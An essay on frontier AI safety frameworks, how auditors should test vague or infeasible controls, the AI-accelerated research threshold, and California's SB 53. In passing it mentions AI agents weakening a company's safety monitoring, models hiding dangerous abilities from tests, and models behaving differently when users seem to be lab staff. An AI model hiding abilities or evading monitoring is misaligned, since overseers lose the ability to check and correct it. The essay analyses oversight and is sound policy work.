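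Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed the most in Version 3.0. Both the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that some of these were unilateral commitments in the old policy.

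Anthropic also took on new duties to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, can ask for an outside review of a risk report.

### Protecting model weights from a state

Protecting model weights from a powerful government is the hardest security commitment for a single company to keep. A state can recruit an employee, tamper with hardware before delivery, or use a flaw in software the company bought. RAND, an American research organisation, has a five-level scale for this kind of security. Roughly, a company at level 4 can stop most ordinary operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, and a company at level 5 can stop most of their top-priority operations. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably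 require help from national security agencies.

For AI that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly level 4. It commits itself to completing "moonshot R&D for security" projects, which explore unconventional ways to stop the best-resourced attackers. By April 2026 it had launched the projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. An auditor can check whether the projects have staff and whether they finish. But a company can complete a research project without finding a way to stop a foreign intelligence agency, so the weights may be no safer.

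Stelling and colleagues give G42 90% for its written security standard, the highest score for this criterion. One of its security levels requires theft of the weights to be "highly unlikely", even by a state-sponsored group. The standard is clear, but if G42 has no means of meeting it, the high score is for a control that isn't feasible. Google DeepMind gets 75% for tying its thresholds to RAND's security levels, though it describes the stronger security as "recommended". OpenAI gets 10% because it doesn't say what level of security would be enough.

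Anthropic argues that one company's precautions do little if its rivals take none. Suppose that five companies have equally capable models and that each has an independent 20% chance of losing its weights to a hostile state in a given year. The chance that the state steals at least one model is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

If one company cuts its own chance to 2%, the total falls only to

1 − 0.98 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 60%.

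The benefit is even smaller if the thieves respond by trying harder elsewhere. But this reasoning works only while the models are about equally capable. If one company is a year ahead, its weights are the ones worth stealing, and the risk of theft depends mostly on that company's own security.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic accounts for this in an appendix on competitors. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument, it will match their overall risk reduction, with delays if necessary.

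Both commitments depend on facts about other companies, which Anthropic concedes it may not be able to establish. The second no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. Neither applies if the evidence is unclear, so in practice they may bind the company very rarely. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but an auditor can't test a promise to consider something.

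OpenAI's policy, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI says it will first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it will remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind added its provision in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, in September 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company may now justify a release by how little risk the release adds relative to competitors, but the framework gives no method for weighing this.

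OpenAI's clause is easier to audit because it depends on a rival's release, which outsiders can see, and requires the company to announce what it has done. An auditor could find the release, look for the announcement and compare their dates. Neither company defines how large an increase in risk would be too large.

Standards could also fall gradually. If two companies keep relaxing their safeguards in response to each other, each step adds only slightly to the existing risk, but after several rounds both could have much weaker safeguards than they started with. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others carry on with weaker safeguards. A company could address both concerns by setting a written minimum that it will maintain regardless of what its competitors do.

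### Correction or retreat

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, defends the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, the old text wrongly appeared to be a binding promise, and readers are better off with goals labeled as goals.

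Some of those goals are quite specific. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a target of finding ways round its biological and chemical filters, by 1 January 2027, at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run since April. Unlike most of the old commitments, the goal has a measure, a pass mark and a date, but Anthropic judged its own result.

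One reason to call the change to insider security in version 2.2 a retreat is that it took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which the company applied the ASL-3 safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic found a mistake in its reasoning about threats or found that it could not meet the standard by the release date.

Anthropic also dropped a commitment it could have kept. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, quote an early version of the company's policy, which promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". The promise was gone by the March 2025 version, and the changelog gives no reason. Keeping it would have required money and planning, but no new science or cooperation from rivals. Without such planning, a pause becomes more expensive, which gives the company a stronger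 reason to avoid one when it is needed.

Other companies have explained less. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4, released in July, exceeded thresholds for hacking ability that xAI had set in its February draft and left out in August. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as roughly doubling the rate of AI progress seen from 2020 to 2024. The next version changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which gives an auditor no number to check.

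Anthropic's revisions were probably a mixture of corrections and retreats. The sixfold buffer was a mistake, and a promise to stop a major government's spies may have been one too. Dropping the plan for a pause looks more like a retreat. To judge a revision, an auditor can ask whether the old control was feasible, whether the company gave its reason before a release depended on the change, and whether anything replaced the lost protection. A public record of changes also protects a company that is honestly correcting a mistake, particularly where it can be fined for departing from its published policy.

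A company with a looser safety policy can still act cautiously. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Version 3.1 of its policy had already made clear that the company could pause even when the policy did not require it. But a company that pauses at its own discretion can also decide when to resume.

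### A threshold in use

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It matters because all the other dangers in the policy could then arrive sooner. Under version 3.4, a company-wide test applies in addition to one for models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic considers the threshold met if

- it observes or expects twice the rate of progress in AI capabilities that it would see without significant help from AI;
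- it is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling; and
- the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Twice the rate means two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and software efficiency, a ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that this is different from making researchers twice as productive, after readers found the earlier wording ambiguous. It revised the definition again in July and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

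Anthropic said in an August risk report that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

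In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thinks the company may plausibly have crossed the threshold by then.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the companion study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

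Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole.

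Two competent assessors could easily have disagreed about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. The table applies four reasonable readings of "double" to METR's figures.

| Reading | Evidence | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|
| The best estimate is at least 2 | 1.9 | No |
| The figure is almost certainly above 2 | The interval starts at 1.5 | No |
| Nobody can rule out 2 | The interval ends at 2.8 | Yes |
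| The company expects to reach 2 | A forecast | Depends on the forecast |

The choice of comparison also leaves room for disagreement. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. If AI was already speeding up research during the earlier period, the comparison also understates the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster.

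Including expectations in the threshold is still sensible. A company that waits until it has observed a doubling may have little time left to prepare. But the policy doesn't specify how far ahead to look or how confident to be, so one assessor could ask about next month and another about next year. A clearer version might read:

> Each quarter, we will compare the growth of our capability index over the past year with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. We will treat the threshold as met if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is at least 2, or if we think the best estimate will more likely than not reach 2 within six months. An outside reviewer will check the calculation and the forecast. The threshold will not apply if the reviewer finds that AI caused less than a quarter of the acceleration.

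With METR's interval, both assessors would have said yes. This version would produce some false alarms, because a noisy index has a wide interval. The company would also have to justify the period it chose for comparison and write down its forecast, which would still be a judgement.

It's also unclear what Anthropic must do once the threshold is met. It requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed it but none of its current models has, the requirement may not apply yet. Anthropic can commission the review anyway, and it has already let METR examine the August report. An auditor should still ask Anthropic to fix the wording, because the company may be less willing to have the next report reviewed.

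### Whether policies claim too much confidence

Collman and colleagues raise a more basic objection after reviewing earlier versions of five policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They argue that the companies list the dangers they can foresee, guard against those, and treat all others as small enough to ignore. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, though the views in the essay are their own.

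Collman and colleagues add missing words to sentences from the companies' safety policies. For example, Google DeepMind describes its safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", which they change to models that "we assess to" pose such risks. The difference matters because a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't show that it lacks one.

Anthropic said in its safety policy that it did not understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. In the same policy, it promised a compelling case that no threat it had left out posed a substantial risk. It is hard to see how the company could make that case about persuasion without understanding it better.

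Collman and colleagues want each company to estimate the total risk from its work, including dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop if the estimate exceeds the expected benefits. They accept that the number may be a guess. They point out that NASA publishes estimates of catastrophic failure, and that others can criticise a company's number once it is published.

The best argument against estimating total risk is that a number without a method can be worse than admitting ignorance. NASA can test valves and engines, but AI companies can't test for dangers nobody has imagined. One honest expert might put the risk at 0.1% and another at 20%, and a company could choose whichever estimate allowed it to continue. A policy can also be cautious without such an estimate, for example by requiring stronger safeguards whenever tests can't rule out a dangerous ability.

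Companies have also begun to discuss what they might have missed. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that severe and pervasive misalignment it has not detected is "very unlikely". The limitations section covers the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes. Critics can challenge this argument step by step, which they could not do when the company left the subject out.

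This is a good reply to the demand for a single figure, but it doesn't justify treating a clean test as proof of safety. A developer can measure part of what its tests miss. It could have one team train ten models to hide a dangerous ability, mix them with ten ordinary models, and ask a second team to find the ones hiding it. If the second team finds six, the tests missed 40% of them, and the policy should include that figure beside the threshold. The true miss rate could be higher, because a model that learned to hide an ability on its own may be harder to catch than one trained to do it.

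## How auditors should test and report such controls

An auditor can learn from reading a policy that a control is vague or impossible, but once inside the company, they must still decide how to test the control and what to report. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) addresses both questions for outside reviewers who check whether a developer follows its own safety policy. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews. Much of the method comes from financial and security auditing.

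Suppose a developer's policy includes the sentence "We monitor conversations for biological misuse and respond promptly", and the developer hires an auditor to check whether it follows the policy.

### Scope and criteria

The developer will probably suggest an audit of its public chatbot. It may also run an unfiltered copy for its own researchers and a customised version for a government agency, and readers would learn nothing about either from a clean report on the chatbot. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this "portfolio blindness". They also warn of configuration drift, where the model stays the same but someone loosens a filter or connects a new tool after the audit.

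The auditor and the audited organisation should agree in writing which versions, clauses and dates the audit covers, which records and staff the auditor can access, and that the auditor may report unfavourable findings. The first page of the report should list anything they leave out of the audit. Desai points out that customers might otherwise mistake a narrow finding for an endorsement of the whole system.

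Next, the auditor decides which clauses are suitable criteria in the accountants' sense. Some clauses contain no promise. Homewood and colleagues quote one from Anthropic's 2025 policy, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model. Nothing Anthropic did could break that clause, so an auditor should list it as a statement of intent and leave it ungraded. A clause such as "respond promptly" is harder to handle because it does contain a promise, but two auditors could disagree about whether three days is prompt.

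### Three ways to assess a vague commitment

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess a company's commitments. A reviewer can grade each commitment as written, the company can convert the commitments into specific controls for the reviewer to check, or the reviewer can rate the company's processes on a maturity scale. The table applies each method to one of their examples, a commitment to "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report".

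| Route | What happens to the clause | What could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Grade as it stands | The reviewer asks whether anyone inside and outside the company gave feedback | One friendly email from a colleague and one from a consultant |
| Convert into controls | The company first writes, for example, "Two outside biologists comment on the draft ten days before the release decision, and the head of safety answers each comment in writing" | Comments and answers on file for every report in the sample |
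| Maturity scale | The reviewer places the feedback process on a scale from 1 (reactive) to 5 (optimised) | A documented process that staff follow consistently, usually level 3 |

Grading a policy's text as written takes little effort, and outsiders can match each grade to a sentence in the policy. This works well for a clause such as "we will publish a report every six months", but the grade for a vague clause depends mostly on the reviewer.

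Controls give staff something definite to do and show the company which part failed, but their quality depends on who writes them. In a mock example, Homewood and colleagues list five controls for keeping a safety case accurate after release, including two designated monitors and a "quarterly threat-model review". A company could have all five in place while its safety case was wrong, because none of them requires anyone to correct it. An auditor should check that the controls would achieve the objective before checking whether they exist.

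A maturity scale suits work that is hard to assess with a yes or no, such as forecasting when a model will become dangerous. But the descriptions of the levels tend to be vague too. For forecasting, level 3 requires that forecasts are "fully integrated into management decisions", and two reviewers could disagree about that as easily as about "promptly". A company can also reach level 3 even if its forecasts are consistently wrong.

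Homewood and colleagues suggest minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of the review, and the last two use controls. In the minimalist version, the reviewer grades the policy as it stands and relies on high-level sources such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the company announces only that a review took place. That would be a poor choice for a policy full of vague clauses, because almost any company would pass and outsiders would not see why.

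### Certifying a promise the company never made

When an auditor converts a clause into a control, the audit report can mislead readers about what the company promised. Suppose a policy promises to "regularly" review who has access to the model's weights. The auditor decides that this means every three months, finds four reviews in the year, and reports that the company keeps its commitment. A bank that buys the model will reasonably conclude that the company promised quarterly reviews. The next year the company does only one review, which breaks no promise because the auditor made up the three-month interval.

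The company can avoid this by adopting the control itself, in writing, before the start of the period the auditor will test. In the report, the auditor should print the original clause beside the control and give an opinion only on the control. ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard, already requires that the criteria be available to the intended readers.

A company could decide that reviewing access "regularly" means every two years. The auditor can still test whether it does so, and should add that two years is too long an interval to catch an employee who changed teams and kept access. The bank would then at least know how often the company reviews access and why that is inadequate.

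When a clause lacks a deadline, it is safer for the auditor to point that out and let the company choose one. Auditors may want to draft the control themselves because they know what would pass, but they would then be checking their own work.

### Testing design and operation

Suppose the developer replaces "respond promptly" with "Within 24 hours of our filter flagging a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it and suspends the account if the user was seeking help with a weapon". The auditor first tests the design with a walkthrough, following one flagged conversation from the filter to the reviewer's decision. This might reveal that the reviewer can't suspend business accounts, which would be a serious gap even if every review was on time.

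To test operation, the auditor samples records from the whole period. Suppose the filter flagged 40,000 conversations in a year and the auditor checks 60 at random. If a share *p* of all reviews was late, the chance of finding no late ones in the sample is

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰,

which falls below 5% once *p* reaches about 4.9%. With a clean sample, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 20 reviews were late. That still allows for almost 2,000 late reviews. If two of the 60 were late, the limit rises to about 10%.

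The auditor must draw the sample from the filter's own log, because a list of completed reviews would leave out every conversation that nobody read. Even the full log can't show that the filter was always running, because a filter that is switched off flags nothing. The auditor should therefore also check the number of flags per day and ask about any sudden drop. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring, which shows that a documented monitoring control can fail in operation.

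The auditor can also send test requests through the chatbot. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user seemed to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The auditor should therefore send test requests from accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts, without telling the team that runs the filter.

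Auditors rarely learn enough from records alone. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. An engineer may know that reviewers clear the queue in bulk on Friday afternoons, a pattern an auditor would find in the timestamps only by looking for it. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may keep quiet for fear of retaliation or of breaching a confidentiality agreement. They recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and a clear statement from management of what staff may disclose.

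### What to report when nobody can carry out a control

Auditors in other fields already have names for most of what an auditor of AI safety frameworks might find. The definitions below come from accounting, quality management and payment card security.

- Design deficiency: under AS 2201, a standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a necessary control is missing, or the existing one would not always meet its objective even if it operated as designed. A misuse filter that works only in English is an example if the company sells its chatbot in France.
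- Nonconformity: ISO 9000, the vocabulary for quality management, defines this as "non-fulfilment of a requirement". The auditor does not have to show that anyone came to harm. Anthropic's late test in the first year of its policy was a nonconformity, although it was only three days late.
- Accepted compensating control: the payment card standard PCI DSS lets a company use a substitute if a legitimate, documented constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement as stated. The substitute must match the intent and rigour of the original and go beyond what the standard already requires. A start-up that rents its model and can't retest the built-in filter might add and test a filter of its own.
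- Scope limitation: under ISA 705, the international standard on modified audit opinions, the auditor could not obtain enough appropriate evidence on some matter. If the possible effects are material but confined to that matter, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves everything "except for" it. Deleted logs could lead to this result.
- Disclaimer of opinion: also under ISA 705, the evidence is missing and the possible effects are both material and pervasive, so the auditor refuses to give an opinion.

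A disclaimer is different from an adverse opinion, in which the auditor has the evidence and concludes that the problems are material and pervasive.

None of these categories quite fits a vague clause. The developer that promised to respond "promptly" may have perfect records, so a scope limitation would wrongly suggest that it had lost or withheld some. The auditor lacks a criterion to judge those records against. If an auditor discovers this after accepting the job, ISAE 3000 requires them to consider withdrawing. An auditor who continues has to give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or a disclaimer. The report should then state that nobody could determine compliance with the clause as written, and name the missing detail.

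When a control is clear but impossible to implement, the auditor should report two findings: a nonconformity, because the company did not do what it promised, and a design deficiency, because no company could have done it. If the auditor records only the nonconformity, the company will probably add staff or training and fail again next year. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could delay a release until it complies in key areas. If one of those areas included an impossible control, the company could never release anything under that rule, or more likely it would learn to ignore its auditor.

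The sixfold safety buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy is a real example. The US Government Accountability Office expects a finding to cover the criteria, the condition (what the auditor found), the cause and the effect. A finding on the buffer might read as follows, with the auditor's outside specialists invented:

> We found a nonconformity arising from a design deficiency. The policy requires tests that establish a sixfold safety buffer between the tested model and a dangerous one, but in one field the company did not design its tests to do this. Its staff told us that their techniques cannot predict such a buffer with confidence, and two outside specialists knew of no method that could. More staff or time would not have corrected the failure. We therefore cannot say how far the tested model was from the threshold. The company should withdraw the sixfold figure, publish its reason for doing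 so, and apply the stronger safeguards to any model whose tests in this field are inconclusive.

The recommendation matters because deleting the buffer without a substitute would reduce protection. Applying the safeguards after an unclear test could serve as a compensating control, though it would be burdensome if most tests were unclear. The auditor can report that a substitute works, but if the law imposes the requirement, only a regulator can formally excuse the company from it.

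Companies may also refuse to hand over evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite ISA 705 and a PCAOB standard as precedents. Those standards are more cautious and generally call for a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. An auditor who has not seen the logs doesn't know whether they show a failure. But a company with something to hide would rather receive a disclaimer than a finding of failure. The auditor can make refusal less attractive by listing the records the company withheld and the reason it gave.

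### A standard that every audit could pass

Auditors need standards for their own work, and those can be as vague as a safety policy. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines ASB 018, an American standard from 2020 for software that compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the DNA supports one explanation over another. A forensic laboratory has to test the software before using it in casework, and the paper treats these tests as audits. One aim of the standard is to establish which kinds of DNA sample a laboratory can analyse reliably.

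The researchers found five public audit reports, all on a program called STRmix. They listed every action that the standard says a laboratory "shall" take, read ambiguous wording as permissively as possible, and looked in each report for a passage that could satisfy each requirement. All five reports could be read as compliant. None used the observed failures to set limits on which samples the laboratory should analyse.

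The wording explains much of this. Laboratories must "consider" the effect of misjudging how many people contributed to a sample, a number that the analyst has to estimate and often gets wrong. In one New York audit, analysts underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person samples. But two other laboratories ran their main accuracy tests with the true number, which analysts would not know in a real case, so those tests showed how well the software works when the analyst makes no mistake.

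Laboratories must also "address" precision, meaning how much the result varies between repeated runs. The Maryland State Police used a single four-person sample in its precision test. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach, Florida, relied partly on its tests of an earlier version of the software. The standard refers to "predetermined specifications" but doesn't require anyone to write them down. The Maryland police reported false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", though they hadn't said beforehand what rate they would accept.

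This can affect the outcome of a trial. In *United States v. Anderson*, a federal court counted compliance with relevant standards, including this one, in favour of admitting the software's results.

The evidence is limited, since five reports are a small share of the hundred or so that Jin and colleagues think exist, and a real inspector might read the standard more strictly. Two of the five researchers often testify as experts in cases involving such software. Only the Maryland report claims compliance. Three of the others predate the standard, so their authors could not have been trying to exploit its wording. This makes the result more worrying, because it suggests that laboratories could comply without changing what they already did.

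AI audit standards could easily repeat the mistake. A developer told to "consider misuse in languages other than English" could comply by holding a ten-minute meeting. Jin and colleagues recommend that a standard name who does the work, the minimum they must do and the steps that have to come first. Applied to the filter, that might give:

> Before each release, the safeguards team will list every language that accounts for at least 1% of use and write down the highest failure rate it will accept. Outside testers will then try 200 times in each language to get help with a biological weapon. The company will block biology questions in any language where the failure rate exceeds that limit.

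The clause lets the developer set the failure rate, because one figure would not suit every company, but the developer has to commit to it before seeing the results. Jin and colleagues also want standards bodies to involve people who don't use the standard, such as defence lawyers, who have good reason to ask what the least demanding audit would look like.

In the last step of the New York audit, the laboratory dismissed some wrong results, arguing that a "trained analyst" would notice them, but it never tested whether analysts do. AI developers make the same argument when they test a model and its human reviewers separately and assume that the reviewers will catch the model's mistakes.

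### How much access buys how much assurance

Readers of an audit report also need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit if the field grows.

| Level | Time and access | Can reveal | Can miss | Rough cost |
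|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with access to the model and a few internal documents | Obvious gaps between policy and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, with sample logs, decision records and interviews | Negligence, selective use of test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
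| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and staff | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

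In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They considered level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's research speed had some features of level 2, such as internal data and staff interviews, but it covered one question rather than the company's safety practices as a whole.

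An auditor needs at least level 2 to test whether a control operated. At level 1, the auditor could confirm that the developer has written instructions for reviewing flagged conversations but would largely have to take its word that anyone follows them.

Deeper access may help auditors more with an infeasible control than with a badly written one. The company's own test results might show that the technique doesn't work, but even a level 4 auditor may not be able to tell what "regularly" was supposed to mean.

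Auditors should also state when each conclusion expires. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing matters that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, once or twice a year, and monitoring the behaviour of deployed systems continuously. A finding should lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. For example, the report could state that its conclusion about the filter holds only until the company replaces the filter or changes its threshold.

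### Internal auditors

A company's own auditors can find unworkable controls sooner than outsiders can. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, so the managers whose work they check can't easily suppress their findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that internal audit teams are standard in listed companies and banks. Most AI developers' policies don't mention one, as the SaferAI scores showed.

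Gomez and colleagues divide audits into those of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and their results last longer. A new team could sensibly start by reading the safety policy with the engineers who have to carry it out and asking what record each clause produces. If a clause produces none, the company can correct the text before an outside auditor arrives.

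Internal auditors may hesitate to criticise the company that pays them, and the public rarely sees their reports. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. The EU code requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance over how they manage systemic risk, but lets them decide who provides it.

The White House accord includes a similar arrangement. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, an internal team is to check that controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems. The team is to send its reports to an independent board committee, so it can raise problems without going through management.

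### Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord also calls for an external "auditor or evaluator". Desai objects that it does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work. Her objection is still correct, because the accord would not stop a developer from hiring a two-person consultancy that helped write its controls.

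Few firms have all the skills these audits require. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms high on compliance reviews and low on AI expertise, and they rate evaluation firms such as METR the opposite way. An accountant might confirm that a test took place without noticing that it was too easy, while an evaluator might design an excellent test but not check whether the company used the result. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two kinds of firm, which costs more and can make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

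Independence is harder to arrange because the company usually pays the auditor. An audit firm that earns half its income from one developer has a strong reason to avoid issuing a disclaimer. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and, from level 3 upward, payment from a source other than the company.

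Close access to a company can also weaken auditors' independence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo similarly said that auditors who go to Friday drinks with the staff find it harder to criticise them. But auditors kept outside would miss the conversations that Chiodo considers essential, so rotating them every year or so seems better than keeping them out.

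Amodei would let Anthropic redact sensitive information but not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. Some redaction is hard to avoid, since a full account of how to get past the pathogen filter would help the people the filter is meant to stop. The auditor can limit the damage by writing the public summary, marking and explaining each redaction, and sending the full text to the board and, where the law allows, to a regulator.

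## How regulators should respond to controls that cannot be carried out

An auditor can only report that a control is vague or impossible, but a regulator can sometimes order the company to change it. The regulator's response will affect how every company writes its next policy. Suppose the law fines a developer for breaking its own promises. The developer can write "We will retest our filter within ten days of any reported bypass" or "We will retest our filter promptly". If it has a 5% chance of missing the ten-day limit in a given year and the fine is $1 million, the precise promise costs an average of $50,000 a year. The vague promise costs almost nothing because nobody can easily prove the company broke it, so a cautious lawyer would choose "promptly" even if the engineers plan to do the work in three days.

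### What California's law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates this incentive. Its main duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

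- using national, international and industry standards;
- defining and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- applying safeguards based on those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- securing unreleased model weights;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
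- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
- managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight.

The law sets no minimum for any of these. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could comply by saying it does "essentially nothing" about the risks. That may go too far, because the statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a company can be liable for failing to publish a compliant document. California's attorney general could argue that "we will act as appropriate" is not a protocol, though a court might disagree.

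The statute treats the three main faults in a control very differently.

| Fault | Relevant duty | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Vague control | Comply with the framework | Nobody can easily prove a breach |
| Infeasible control | Comply with the framework | A breach, even if the company did its best |
| Overclaimed technique | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework | A violation, unless the statement was in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances |

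The good-faith exception covers only statements, so an honest company that promises a control it cannot carry out has a defence against the charge of misleading people but not against the charge of breaking its framework. The company with the vague control faces the least legal risk of the three.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover. Lawmakers cut it from $10 million and added the good-faith exception late in the process, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the changes. An earlier draft would also have required developers to get annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly's analysis, but the final law does not require them.

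A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new framework. Because it has 30 days to publish and justify a change, it could apparently change the framework, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Breaking that policy would therefore not automatically break the law, although the ban on misleading statements could still cover its contents.

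Stelling and colleagues conclude from their study of twelve companies that current frameworks may work better for improving a company's own risk management than for holding it to account. One reason is that discretionary language limits what a regulator can verify.

### The first accusations

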